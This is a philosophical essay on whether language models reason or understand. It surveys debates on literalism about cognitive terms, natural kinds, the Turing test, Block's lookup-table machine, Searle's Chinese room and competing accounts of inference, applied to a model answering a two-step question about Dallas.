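*On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* (Gamboa, 2023) describes the temporal-difference model. At each moment, the model predicts future reward, compares this prediction and any reward just received with its previous prediction, and uses the mismatch to improve later predictions. Certain dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a pattern much like this mismatch. They fire strongly at an unexpected reward, but once the monkey has learned that a signal precedes the reward, they fire at the signal instead. If the expected reward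 doesn't arrive, their activity drops. In 2001, Suri and Schultz trained an artificial neural network by the temporal-difference rule and found that its signals reproduced features of recordings from monkeys' brains. Figdor concludes that populations of neurons learn to predict rewards in a sense quantitatively similar to the sense in which people, monkeys and rats do.

### From a shared equation to a shared kind

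In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor adapts a traditional argument for the existence of other minds. A person knows that her own choices come from decision-making, and scientists have a model that fits both her choices and those of others. Either the same process produces the others' choices, or she is unique and something else produces theirs. The first hypothesis explains all the cases at once, so it is probably true. The argument does not require the others to be human. Figdor adds that scientists can try a model on anything, but cannot make the data fit. The equations that Volterra used for sharks and the fish they eat have been extended to foxes and rabbits, and even to wages and jobs.

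*Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson, 2020) argues that very different things can satisfy the same equations. Engineers can use the equations of fluid dynamics to predict the flow of cars on a motorway, because density and flow are related in the same way in traffic as in liquids. This does not make traffic a liquid, since the equations leave out nearly everything about the things they describe.

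Figdor's partial answer is that verbs extend to new subjects more readily than nouns do. Traffic flows, for example, although it is not a liquid, and few people would call that a metaphor. If "decide" is like "flow", flies may decide without being much like people. Still, it is doubtful that traffic flows *because* it satisfies the equations. Drayson notes that the same holds for human decisions. Psychologists assumed that people make decisions when they built Ratcliff's model, so the model could not have shown that people do. It is therefore unclear how it could show that flies do.

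Drayson mentions other models of decision-making that do not seem to fit flies. Some describe a person who frames a problem, recalls the options and picks a rule for choosing between them, and others describe activity in a region of the primate cortex. Figdor replies that such models wrongly take an idealised human as the standard. But the drift-diffusion model also began with humans, as Drayson points out, and psychologists designed many of the others to apply regardless of what a thinker is made of.

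The fly experiments provide better evidence than the equation alone, because they reveal something about the process that leads to the choice, which the fit between model and behaviour does not. *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that most of the fixed time in these experiments, about 1.3 seconds, was spent walking. Once the researchers subtracted it, the moment a certain group of neurons first fired predicted how long the flies took to decide, at every level of difficulty and in both normal and mutant flies.

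Figdor (2020), in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, concludes that her position emerges stronger from the criticism. Gamboa quotes her as conceding that fitting the model "does not prove fruit flies make decisions", although she considers it excellent evidence. Gamboa thinks even this is too strong. Under certain assumptions, researchers can translate a drift-diffusion model into a Bayesian one that predicts the same choices and reaction times. In the Bayesian model, the decision-maker generates predictions about the stimulus, compares them with the noisy input and calculates how probable each option is. The two models describe different processes leading to the choice, but behaviour that fits one also fits the other. Good fit by itself is therefore weak evidence for either process, even when the subject is human.

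### Assuming what literalism should prove

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, objects that Figdor's argument begs the question. He imagines a world in which people live among automata that look and behave just like them, until all the people but one have died. The survivor reasons that the others probably have minds because this is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, but he is wrong. Simplicity can help him work out what another person is thinking if he already knows that the person has a mind, but it cannot establish that the mind exists. Likewise, the drift-diffusion model may explain how flies decide if we grant that they decide at all. García Rodríguez points out that Figdor herself says the 2014 experiment did not set out to show that flies make decisions.

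*Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (Figdor, 2020) responds to this objection. According to *Reply to Figdor* (García Rodríguez, 2020), she holds that the main support for literalism is scientific practice, and that the argument from other minds plays only a supporting role. In her view, scientists routinely extend models to new cases and cannot be faulted for assuming that the flies are doing something cognitive. García Rodríguez answers that he is not faulting the scientists, who were not trying to find out how far the word "decide" extends. He argues that Figdor is trying to find this out, so she cannot rely on their assumption.

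His objection is sound if literalism is meant to show that flies decide. If literalism is only a claim about what biologists mean, it can be true despite the objection, because people can mean something literally and be wrong. But then it does not establish whether flies decide, and a literalist about "language models reason" would still have to find out whether they do.

It is also uncertain what the biologists mean. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most of these uses extend senses that the words already had, some of which may have concerned only behaviour. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, observes that the models were highly abstract even when psychologists applied them to people. For example, a student who presses a key in a laboratory decides in a more limited sense than one who decides to emigrate. "Decide" might therefore refer to the same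 thing in the student and the fly, but to something else in ordinary conversation. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, complains that people who give a word a special sense for animals usually treat the animal's capacity as a lesser one, without good reason. A mantis shrimp's vision, for example, is unlike ours but neither inferior nor less real.

### Trapped rats and Move 37

Arguments like this tend to last a long time. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, tries to explain why, beginning with an experiment on rats. Bartal, Decety and Mason reported in 2011 that a rat will free another rat from a restraining cage, although it gains nothing material and is sometimes worse off for it. They concluded that the rat acts to end distress, either its own or its cagemate's, and that this motive is arguably the rodent version of empathy.

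Sceptics replied that the experiment did not show that the rat was trying to help. They wanted evidence that rats act only when the trapped rat is distressed, and that a rat would walk away instead if that calmed its cagemate. A defender can answer that people would fail this test, since someone moved by a friend's grief may hug the friend even though the friend hates being touched. The sceptic can say that the hugger is only relieving his own feelings, and the defender can reply that he could have done so by leaving the room, but neither reply clearly settles the dispute.

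Boyle finds the same pattern in arguments about AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In the second game it played Move 37, which commentators agreed no human would have made, and which turned out to be key to its control of the board. Many people called the move creative. The philosopher Marta Halina notes that AlphaGo searches through possible continuations and picks the move with the highest expected value, somewhat as a person imagines how things might turn out. But AlphaGo could not apply what it had learned even to minor variants of Go. A sceptic can say that creativity requires a more general understanding of the world, and an optimist can deny this.

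Boyle describes the pattern in four steps:

1. Early observations suggest that an animal or a machine has some human capacity.
2. Sceptics point to actual or possible differences from the human case, and conclude that it lacks the capacity.
3. Optimists accept the differences but say that the sceptics are working with too narrow an idea of the capacity.
4. The debate stalls, because it is no longer clear how anyone could settle it or whether anything depends on the answer.

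Disputes about whether language models reason often stall in the same way.

### Two kinds of polar bear

Boyle thinks these questions are worth asking as long as they are about natural kinds. Asking whether rats have empathy then means asking whether some capacity of rats belongs to the same natural kind as human empathy. She adopts Magnus's account, on which a category can be a natural kind for one scientific field but not for another. Magnus uses "field" to mean a range of things to be explained.

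Her example is the brown bears of the ABC islands, which descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. A geneticist therefore has reason to count them as polar bears. An ecologist does not, because they live as brown bears do. Both scientists started from the same samples, the big white bears of the Arctic, and each found a natural kind that includes those samples. The two kinds don't include all the same animals, but neither scientist is mistaken.

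This offers a way round the qua problem, because the field of research determines which kind a word refers to, the role Putnam gave to a marker such as "liquid". Medical researchers who study rats to understand disorders of human empathy need a category based on shared biology. Common descent matters more to someone tracing how empathy arose in our ancestors, while someone comparing distant branches of the animal kingdom might group together capacities that evolved under similar pressures. Boyle concludes that no single answer to whether animals have empathy holds for every field.

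One objection is that natural kinds would then depend on what people find interesting, when natural kinds are supposed to be independent of that. Boyle replies that our interests determine only which field we study. Within the field, the facts determine which categories predict and explain best, and would do so even if nobody studied it.

The account also explains why some objections to nonhuman minds are too easy. The hippocampus is a brain region central to how people imagine possible events, and neither AlphaGo nor a cuttlefish has one. But anyone who asks whether AlphaGo or a cuttlefish imagines possible events already knows this, so the question must concern a broader category than the one human psychology uses. Boyle admits that it is hard to say in advance how broad that category should be.

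People working in the same field can also disagree, because they may not know what the human capacity is. Psychologists have long asked whether animals solve problems by insight, with a sudden "aha!" after getting stuck. Some now suspect that the "aha!" is only a feeling that comes when thinking suddenly becomes easier, and that people solve these problems by several processes. One could conclude that insight does not exist, that the word covers several unrelated things, or that insight is the feeling. Whether a psychologist says that animals have insight depends partly on which conclusion she draws.

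### Banning the word

To tell whether two people who disagree have different fields in mind or different beliefs about the facts, Boyle uses a test from the philosopher David Chalmers. The two people stop using the contested word and look for a sentence without it that was part of their original dispute and that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about the facts; otherwise it is purely verbal.

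If the geneticist and the ecologist stopped saying "polar bear", they might have nothing left to argue about, because they agree about the bears' ancestry, their colour and how they live. Without the word "empathy", the two sides in the rat debate could still disagree about whether a rat would open the cage for a calm cagemate, and an experiment could settle that. In the AlphaGo debate, both sides may already accept Halina's description of how the program works and what it cannot do. If so, their argument over "creative" was largely about the word.

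Boyle does not think that people should always give up a word that fails the test. The two uses of "polar bear" come from attempts to explain the same animals, and new terms would hide this. The scientists might still disagree about which category best explains what was originally striking about the white bears.

Some researchers would rather study the mechanisms behind capacities than ask about whole capacities, but Boyle thinks the same problem would arise. A detailed description of human memory includes particular kinds of brain tissue, which an octopus or a computer will not have. A more abstract description covers only what information the system stores and how the system retrieves it. Whether two mechanisms are the same depends on which description one uses, and that depends on what one wants to explain.

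### Cognition as a cluster

Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, tries to work out such a category for one field, the study of animal minds. He wants to know what separates cognition from simpler processes such as reflexes and conditioning. A type of model cannot draw the line, in his view, because many types are flexible enough to describe almost any sensible inference. He looks instead at the tests that psychologists use, and finds eight abilities that they treat as signs of cognition:

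- responding differently to the same cue in different contexts
- learning to solve new problems quickly
- sorting things into classes with firm boundaries
- learning abstract relations, such as same and different
- combining information from several senses
- stopping or reversing a learned response when circumstances change
- putting things in order along a scale
- forming expectations about the world and noticing when something violates them

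Vervet monkeys have a special call for eagles. A monkey in a treetop that hears it runs out of the tree, while one in the bushes goes deeper into cover. In a test of ordering, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. The animal has been rewarded equally often for choosing each, so if it prefers B, it has probably put the items in order.

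None of the eight abilities is necessary for cognition, but having only one or two is not enough. An animal that falls ill after eating something can learn very quickly to avoid its taste. Buckner does not count this as cognition, because the process links little besides tastes and nausea, and the animal cannot easily suppress the response. To form a natural kind, the abilities must also tend to occur together because of some shared mechanism. Buckner points to possible brain mechanisms but admits there is little direct evidence that the abilities occur together, since most laboratories specialise in one or two of the tests.

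García Rodríguez proposes a looser view, on which a process is cognitive if it has any of an open-ended list of features. Neurons then qualify as untypical cases, much as a cucumber is an untypical fruit. This makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to include new cases, since we could then infer little about what else a thing can do from its being cognitive. On Buckner's stricter view, choosing between two odours would not be enough to show that a fly's behaviour is cognitive. It would help to know whether the same flies can reverse what they have learned or apply it to unfamiliar odours.

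### Do models reason?

Boyle would first ask what each party to this question wants to explain. The parties might be a psychologist who studies human thought and an engineer who tests AI systems. The psychologist wants to know how children get better at reasoning, why adults make the mistakes they do and what abilities a brain injury takes away. A category that included language models would probably help her less than one limited to creatures with brains and childhoods, so in her field the answer may well be no.

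The engineer wants to predict which problems a system will solve. If a model correctly identifies which of four colleagues can chair a meeting on Thursday, she needs to know whether it will manage with seven colleagues and different constraints. It would help her to know whether the model uses the constraints to work out the answer or recalls a similar puzzle. This distinction might be equally useful for predicting how people will do. If it is, and if the model does work out the answer from the constraints, then in her field the model reasons.

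Both answers depend on evidence, and they could both be correct. The psychologist and the engineer can find out whether they really disagree by avoiding the word "reason" and each predicting how the model will do with the seven colleagues. If they make the same prediction and agree about how the model reaches its answers, their dispute was probably about which category to use. If only one of them expects it to fail, they can run the test.

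Rebecca Lowe, who connects reasoning with guilt, might not be satisfied with either answer. She wants to know what sort of thing can deserve blame, and she may not be able to learn that from a category chosen for predicting and explaining behaviour.

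## Imagined machines that answer well by a different process

To test whether words such as "thinking" and "understanding" depend on how a system produces its answers, philosophers have mostly imagined machines that converse as well as people do but work very differently. An engineer who wants to know whether a model will cope with a harder puzzle has good reason to care how it solved an easy one, but that doesn't show that these words depend on the process.

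### Judging by the conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. They exchange typed messages so that the interrogator can't see or hear the players. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

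Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking and did not define the word. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine loses the game. Losing therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think, but he took winning seriously as evidence that it can. He compared the game to an oral examination, in which a teacher finds out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet why it mentions a summer's day and not a winter's day. The author says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the author replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing thought that few people who heard a machine keep up such answers would class it with a recording of someone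 reading a sonnet.

Language models now do well at versions of Turing's imitation game. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes a randomised, controlled experiment with three parties, as in Turing's original. According to *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a particular persona. But in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025), which set no time limit, only one participant mistook the older GPT-4 for a person. (The five minutes and 70% that people often quote as the pass mark come from Turing's prediction about the year 2000, not from his criterion.) According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), in which a model passed in Finnish, such results do not depend on the model alone.

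Wittgenstein, whose 1939 lectures Turing had attended, also focused on outward behaviour but proposed no test. In *Philosophical Investigations* he remarks that we can ascribe sight, deafness or consciousness only to living human beings and to things that behave like them (section 281). He likewise remarks that people attribute thinking only to a human being "and what is like one", though they also attribute it to dolls and spirits (section 360). He is describing how people use the word "think", and he denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement.

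The remark does not settle which likeness counts. Wittgenstein observes that we do not say a parrot or a gramophone talks to itself, although both produce words. Unlike a gramophone, a chatbot can answer questions, but it has no face and no childhood. Before chatbots became common, Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, asked small groups of English speakers whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think. For a machine, 26% said yes, compared with 36% for a computer and 48% for a robot, although nearly everyone agreed that computers and robots are machines. Perhaps the figure was highest for robots because the word brought to mind something with arms and legs.

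### A machine that looks up its replies

Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and printing a stock reply. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block therefore improves the outward view so that it doesn't depend on a judge. The improved view is that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all rather than being clever, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

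The programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many strings of letters that a person can type in that time. They keep the conversations in which one party's remarks all make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

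If Block is right, the ability to converse, however good, is not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its replies. Block calls this view psychologism and denies that it is a prejudice against unfamiliar minds. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, and psychologists then found that they process information very differently from us, Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up a stored reply, are too simple to count as intelligent.

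Critics might say that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. We withdraw the praise without feeling that we have redefined anything. Block also cites Putnam's point that a thing can fit the stereotype of a kind without belonging to it. In a footnote, he comes close to the argument from samples. He would argue that "intelligence" refers to whatever natural kind human information processing belongs to, if there is a single one, provided that the processing meets some minimal description, which table-searching would not meet.

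*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, counts against it. Defending this view requires finding a remark to which the machine would respond as no intelligent speaker would. A question about this morning's news is a possible candidate, since the programmers finished their list long ago, but Block had already argued that a castaway with no news for 25 years could still be intelligent.

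### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of strings of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, is

> 50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

Nearly all possible 100-token paragraphs are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, sensible ones. Block gives a rough figure of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. This defence is fair, but it means we can learn nothing from the example about any machine that exists.

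Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can store. They trained networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a network could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights). At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes, which is less than one bit for every 10^17 of those sensible paragraphs.

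The figure depends on the method. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for its own small networks. Morris and colleagues also trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters. But no plausible correction would make up a shortfall of this size. A designer could save space by exploiting regularities among the paragraphs, such as a gap that almost any name can fill. However, a machine that rebuilds sentences from regularities is no longer just looking them up, and it has lost some of the simplicity that Block objected to.

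A model cannot store all its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text but could hold only about 3.6 gigabytes of it. When they trained networks on real text, the networks memorised it until they were full, then began to learn general patterns.

Models copy some passages from their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found copied spans of 50 tokens or more, often from text that occurs a hundred or more times in that data. But most output is not copied. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), models received the first half of documents from their training data, and over 99% of their continuations matched the original for six words or fewer. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checked the output of two families of models against their full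 training corpora and found that almost all sequences longer than six words were new.

Matching strings is an imperfect way to tell whether a model is repeating its training text. A model can put old content into new words, as *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out. It can also complete a text word for word without having seen that exact text, according to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025).

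Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not literally "Blockheads", the usual name for Block's machine, but they describe a subtler doubt. A model might succeed by interpolation, handling cases similar enough to its training examples, and fail where those examples give little support. Models could therefore work in many ways other than by looking up answers in a table, from blending familiar examples to applying general rules. Block's argument does not establish where in this range intelligence begins. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing and wishes he could say more about what that is.

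### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program is enough for understanding. He is arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example is the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers as a person would, although the story doesn't say.

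Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, some of the symbols are stories, some are questions about them, and the ones he hands back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that the computer doesn't either.

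According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outside the room. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This inference is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's eyeballs can be round though he isn't. Searle's other answer is harder to meet. He asks what reason there is, apart from the good answers, to believe that something else inside the man understands Chinese, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough for understanding.

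The robot reply is to connect the computer to a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some causal link to hamburgers. Searle imagines himself inside the robot, where some of his symbols come from the camera and others move the legs, but all he sees is more symbols. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding.

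The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by having the man in the Chinese room operate a set of water pipes instead of following rules. Each connection in the pipes stands for a synapse, and the man opens and closes valves until the answer comes out. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese, and says that the simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but not the brain's causal powers. He grants that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a person, we would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind until we learned how it worked.

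### What the samples of understanding share

Searle relies on what he calls clear cases. He understands stories in English, and his car understands nothing. In the terms of the argument from samples, he thinks that the human cases share certain causal powers of the brain. Martians with brains made of something other than neurons might also understand, but he thinks research would have to settle this, just as it would have to settle whether photosynthesis is possible with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. But he does not identify the causal powers, so he gives no way to check whether a Martian has them.

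His opponents think the human cases share an organisation of processes, which other materials could also have. Both sides can agree that the samples fix what "understanding" refers to, since they disagree only about what makes something the same kind of thing as the samples. Block sides with the opponents here, though he has doubts about functionalism. He thinks that some systems run by little men shuffling symbols would be intelligent, and that others would not be, because the causal relations among their states do not match those among ours.

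A computer model of a leaf makes no sugar, but a computer that simulates someone adding 17 and 18 does add them. A system that copies the formal structure of understanding would therefore lack understanding if understanding is like photosynthesis, but would have it if understanding is like addition and the copy is good enough. The answer may also differ between mental terms, and reasoning seems closer to addition than pain does.

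### Verdicts on distant cases

Both thought experiments rely on the reader's verdict about something nobody has met. The Chinese room is also less like a real computer than it sounds, because picturing a man with a rulebook leaves out the amount of computation involved. If a model used a trillion parameters for each token, a person doing its arithmetic by hand, at one step a second, would need roughly 60,000 years to produce a single token.

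Such verdicts can change with the way one tells the story. Block had once described a robot controlled by an army of people, and expected readers to deny that it had a mind. William Lycan replied that a reader shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a human brain, watching the other molecules bounce about, would be just as inclined to deny that this was anyone's experience. Block accepts that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to rely on alone, and says we should look for their source. *Philosophical Investigations* contains a more radical doubt. We know what it means to say that it is five o'clock here, but this does not give sense to "It's five o'clock on the sun". "Understands" might similarly lose its meaning when someone applies it to a man and some water pipes.

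These doubts weaken Block's example less than Searle's. The machine's process is so simple that the reason for the verdict is easy to find, and an ordinary case supports the same verdict: a teacher who finds the answer key under a pupil's desk also stops crediting the pupil with reasoning. Searle's example requires a verdict on whether the right organisation would be enough for understanding. That depends on what happens in people when they understand a story, which nobody knew in 1980 and nobody fully knows now, so a confident verdict is not much help.

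## Whether a model that solves a multi-step problem is reasoning

Suppose a user asks a model to name, in one word, the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The question doesn't mention Texas, so a person would probably answer in two steps, recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may have gone through similar steps internally. But it may also have gone straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because these words often occur near one another in its training text.

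Philosophers disagree about what would make the two-step process count as reasoning. Some require the thinker to appreciate that the premises support the conclusion, while others accept any process that applies a general procedure to structured information. Whether the model reasoned therefore depends on both what the network did and which account is right.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

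Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives one of the most demanding accounts. In his example, a person wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian holds that she infers this only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that, a requirement known as the taking condition.

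The condition separates inference from thoughts that merely follow one another. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first thought brings on the second, but it is not his reason for believing the second. Similarly, someone might think of "Austin" whenever she hears "Dallas" and "capital", without working anything out.

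People have used the word "inference" for many other things. Boghossian mentions a child playing hide-and-seek, the unconscious processing behind vision, the computations of machines, and the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. He asks whether all of these form one kind, and answers that it is up to us to say what we are interested in. He is interested in rationality, so he wants a process by which a thinker adopts reasons for a belief, where the reasons can be good or bad and we can hold the thinker responsible for their quality. The child's inference meets this standard, but a machine's computations do not, because we hold at most its designers, builders or users responsible.

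Boghossian rejects the third step of the argument from samples, because the kind he picks out does not include models. But he allows that a broader notion, which covers any transition that depends on the content of the states involved, may well include what we are tempted to call inference in animals and machines. Someone who wants to predict which questions a model will answer correctly could accept everything he says about human rationality and still use "reasoning" for a broader kind.

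Responsibility is also a doubtful test of reasoning. Smithies points out in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that we don't blame toddlers or animals for what they do, yet they act for reasons. In his view, responsibility requires an ability to reflect on one's reasons, and a creature without that ability can still have reasons and draw conclusions from them. If he is right, the fact that nobody blames a model for a wrong answer doesn't show that it can't reason.

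### Carroll's regress

The taking condition also faces an older problem. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept, as a further premise, that the original premises imply the conclusion. The tortoise then asks why it should draw the conclusion from this longer list, and the exchange repeats without end.

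Smithies describes two regresses that arise in a similar way for the taking condition. Suppose a person who answers "Austin" has to believe that her two facts about Texas support this answer. She needs a justification for that belief, and if she inferred it from something else, that inference required another belief of the same sort, with its own justification. The second regress arises when she uses the belief, because going from it and the two facts to the answer looks like another inference.

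Boghossian once thought that these problems could not be solved, but now thinks he can solve them. He says that the taking comes from intuition. On his view, some steps simply strike the thinker as valid, and an intuition needs no further justification. To explain how the taking guides the thinker, he compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and who carries out this general intention without inferring anything. Smithies replies that the player makes an unconscious inference. He hits a backhand because he has this intention and believes that the ball is coming to his left.

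Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition. McHugh and Way (2016) agree in *Against the Taking Condition*, where they also examine the reasons for keeping it. One reason is that the condition would explain why it is very odd to infer from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of such things. If everyone who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, someone who did this would be contradicting herself. McHugh and Way answer that we can call her irrational without supposing she holds contradictory beliefs. It would be enough to say that a reasoner must not regard her premises as *failing* to support her conclusion. A system with no views about support at all would meet this much weaker requirement.

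Another objection is that the taking condition is too demanding for ordinary thinkers. In one of Smithies's examples, a toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!" She seems to have inferred who is there, although she has no concept of one claim supporting another. In another, an adult goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the weather forecast, and wakes up knowing that the friend will. Boghossian could reply that the adult had an intuition on waking, but Smithies thinks only an inference can explain why the adult's knowledge depends on what he already knew about the forecast and the friend.

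Some philosophers look for a less intellectual form of taking. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that a feeling about the step can replace a belief that the conclusion follows. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, compares human and animal inference and proposes an unreflective notion of taking. On such views, one would have to check whether a model has a counterpart of the feeling or the unreflective taking, rather than assume that it has none.

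The objections seem to me no bar to using the condition for careful, critical reasoning, but they make it implausible for reasoning in general.

 

Dropping it is not enough for models to count as reasoning, however. Smithies still requires the premises and the conclusion to be states of the whole thinker, not just of a subsystem. He also suggests that such states may have to be accessible to consciousness. If reasoning is a change of belief, as both he and Boghossian assume, a model without beliefs can't reason, no matter how it arrives at "Austin".

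### Rules without reflection

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, ask what sort of mental process inference is, leaving aside rationality and blame. Their method is close to the argument from samples. They begin with agreed cases of inference, such as the wet streets, add cases that psychologists have discovered, and look for what distinguishes them all from mere association.

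Their answer is the "bare inferential transition". A step from one mental state to another is of this type if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states have a language-like structure, with parts that combine as words do in a sentence.
2. The system has a built-in rule that leads from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second.
3. No outside factor, such as a blow to the head, is responsible for the step.

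For example, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will normally also think that Bertha is a cow. The same rule applies to thoughts about red cars and tall buildings, because it depends on a thought's structure, not its subject. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

Unlike inference, association does not change as soon as a person learns a new fact. A man who eats a banana every morning may come to associate bananas with yellow things. If he learns that bananas are really red and that he has been the victim of a prank, he will stop *inferring* that a banana is yellow, but the association will persist until he has often enough met one without the other. The Dallas question allows a similar test. If someone is told that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, and she answers by first recalling that Dallas is in Texas, she will change her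 answer for Dallas, El Paso and Waco at once. A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not change in this way.

An experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite suggests that people make some inferences unconsciously. Participants read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. An association between p and q would normally work in both directions, but the logical rule only allows people to infer q from p.

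It is unclear how to apply this account to a neural network. Engineers call a network's design its "architecture", and the design of a transformer contains no rules of logic. But for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule is built in if the system would follow it whenever nothing interfered, and the weights a network acquires in training could make this true. The requirement of language-like structure is harder to assess, because a network represents things as long lists of numbers with no obvious division into words.

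Their account also allows a system to have a rule and break it often, if other processes keep interfering. A model's answers, right or wrong, are therefore weak evidence of whether it has the rule, and researchers have to look at the mechanism that produces them.

### General procedures and minimal inference

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea draws a broader distinction between two styles of computation. A content-specific computation depends on what its inputs are about. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that has learned to print "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A content-general computation (Shea's term is "non-content-specific") works the same way whatever its inputs are about, as a rule of logic does. Shea thinks that human reasoning with concepts draws on the strengths of both.

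The Dallas question shows why a model might need both learned facts and a general procedure. Nobody can deduce from logic alone that Dallas is in Texas, so a person has to have learned it. But the procedure of finding the state and then looking up its capital works for any city. A model that had only memorised the pair "Dallas" and "Austin" could answer the question without this procedure.

Buckner's account of minimal inference, which he developed with animals in mind, requires still less. Millière and Buckner explain that such inference need not follow rules of logic or use representations that resemble sentences. An animal might compare its situation with a mental map and apply a rule of thumb that works well in its environment. A model would reason in this sense if it used procedures that respond to structure and carry over to new cases, rather than just reproducing memorised pairs of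 inputs and outputs.

| Account | What reasoning requires | What it implies for a model that prints "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason | It does not reason, at least in the sense that matters for judging rationality |
| Bare inferential transitions (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A built-in logical rule acts on the structure of language-like states | It reasons if such a rule combines the two facts about Texas |
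| Content-general computation (Shea) | Some steps work the same way whatever they are about, often alongside content-specific ones | It reasons if the same procedure would serve for other cities and states |
| Minimal inference (Buckner) | Flexible procedures respond to structure, without needing logic or language-like states | It reasons if the procedure generalises and the answer is not just a memorised pair |

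### Familiar content and altered puzzles

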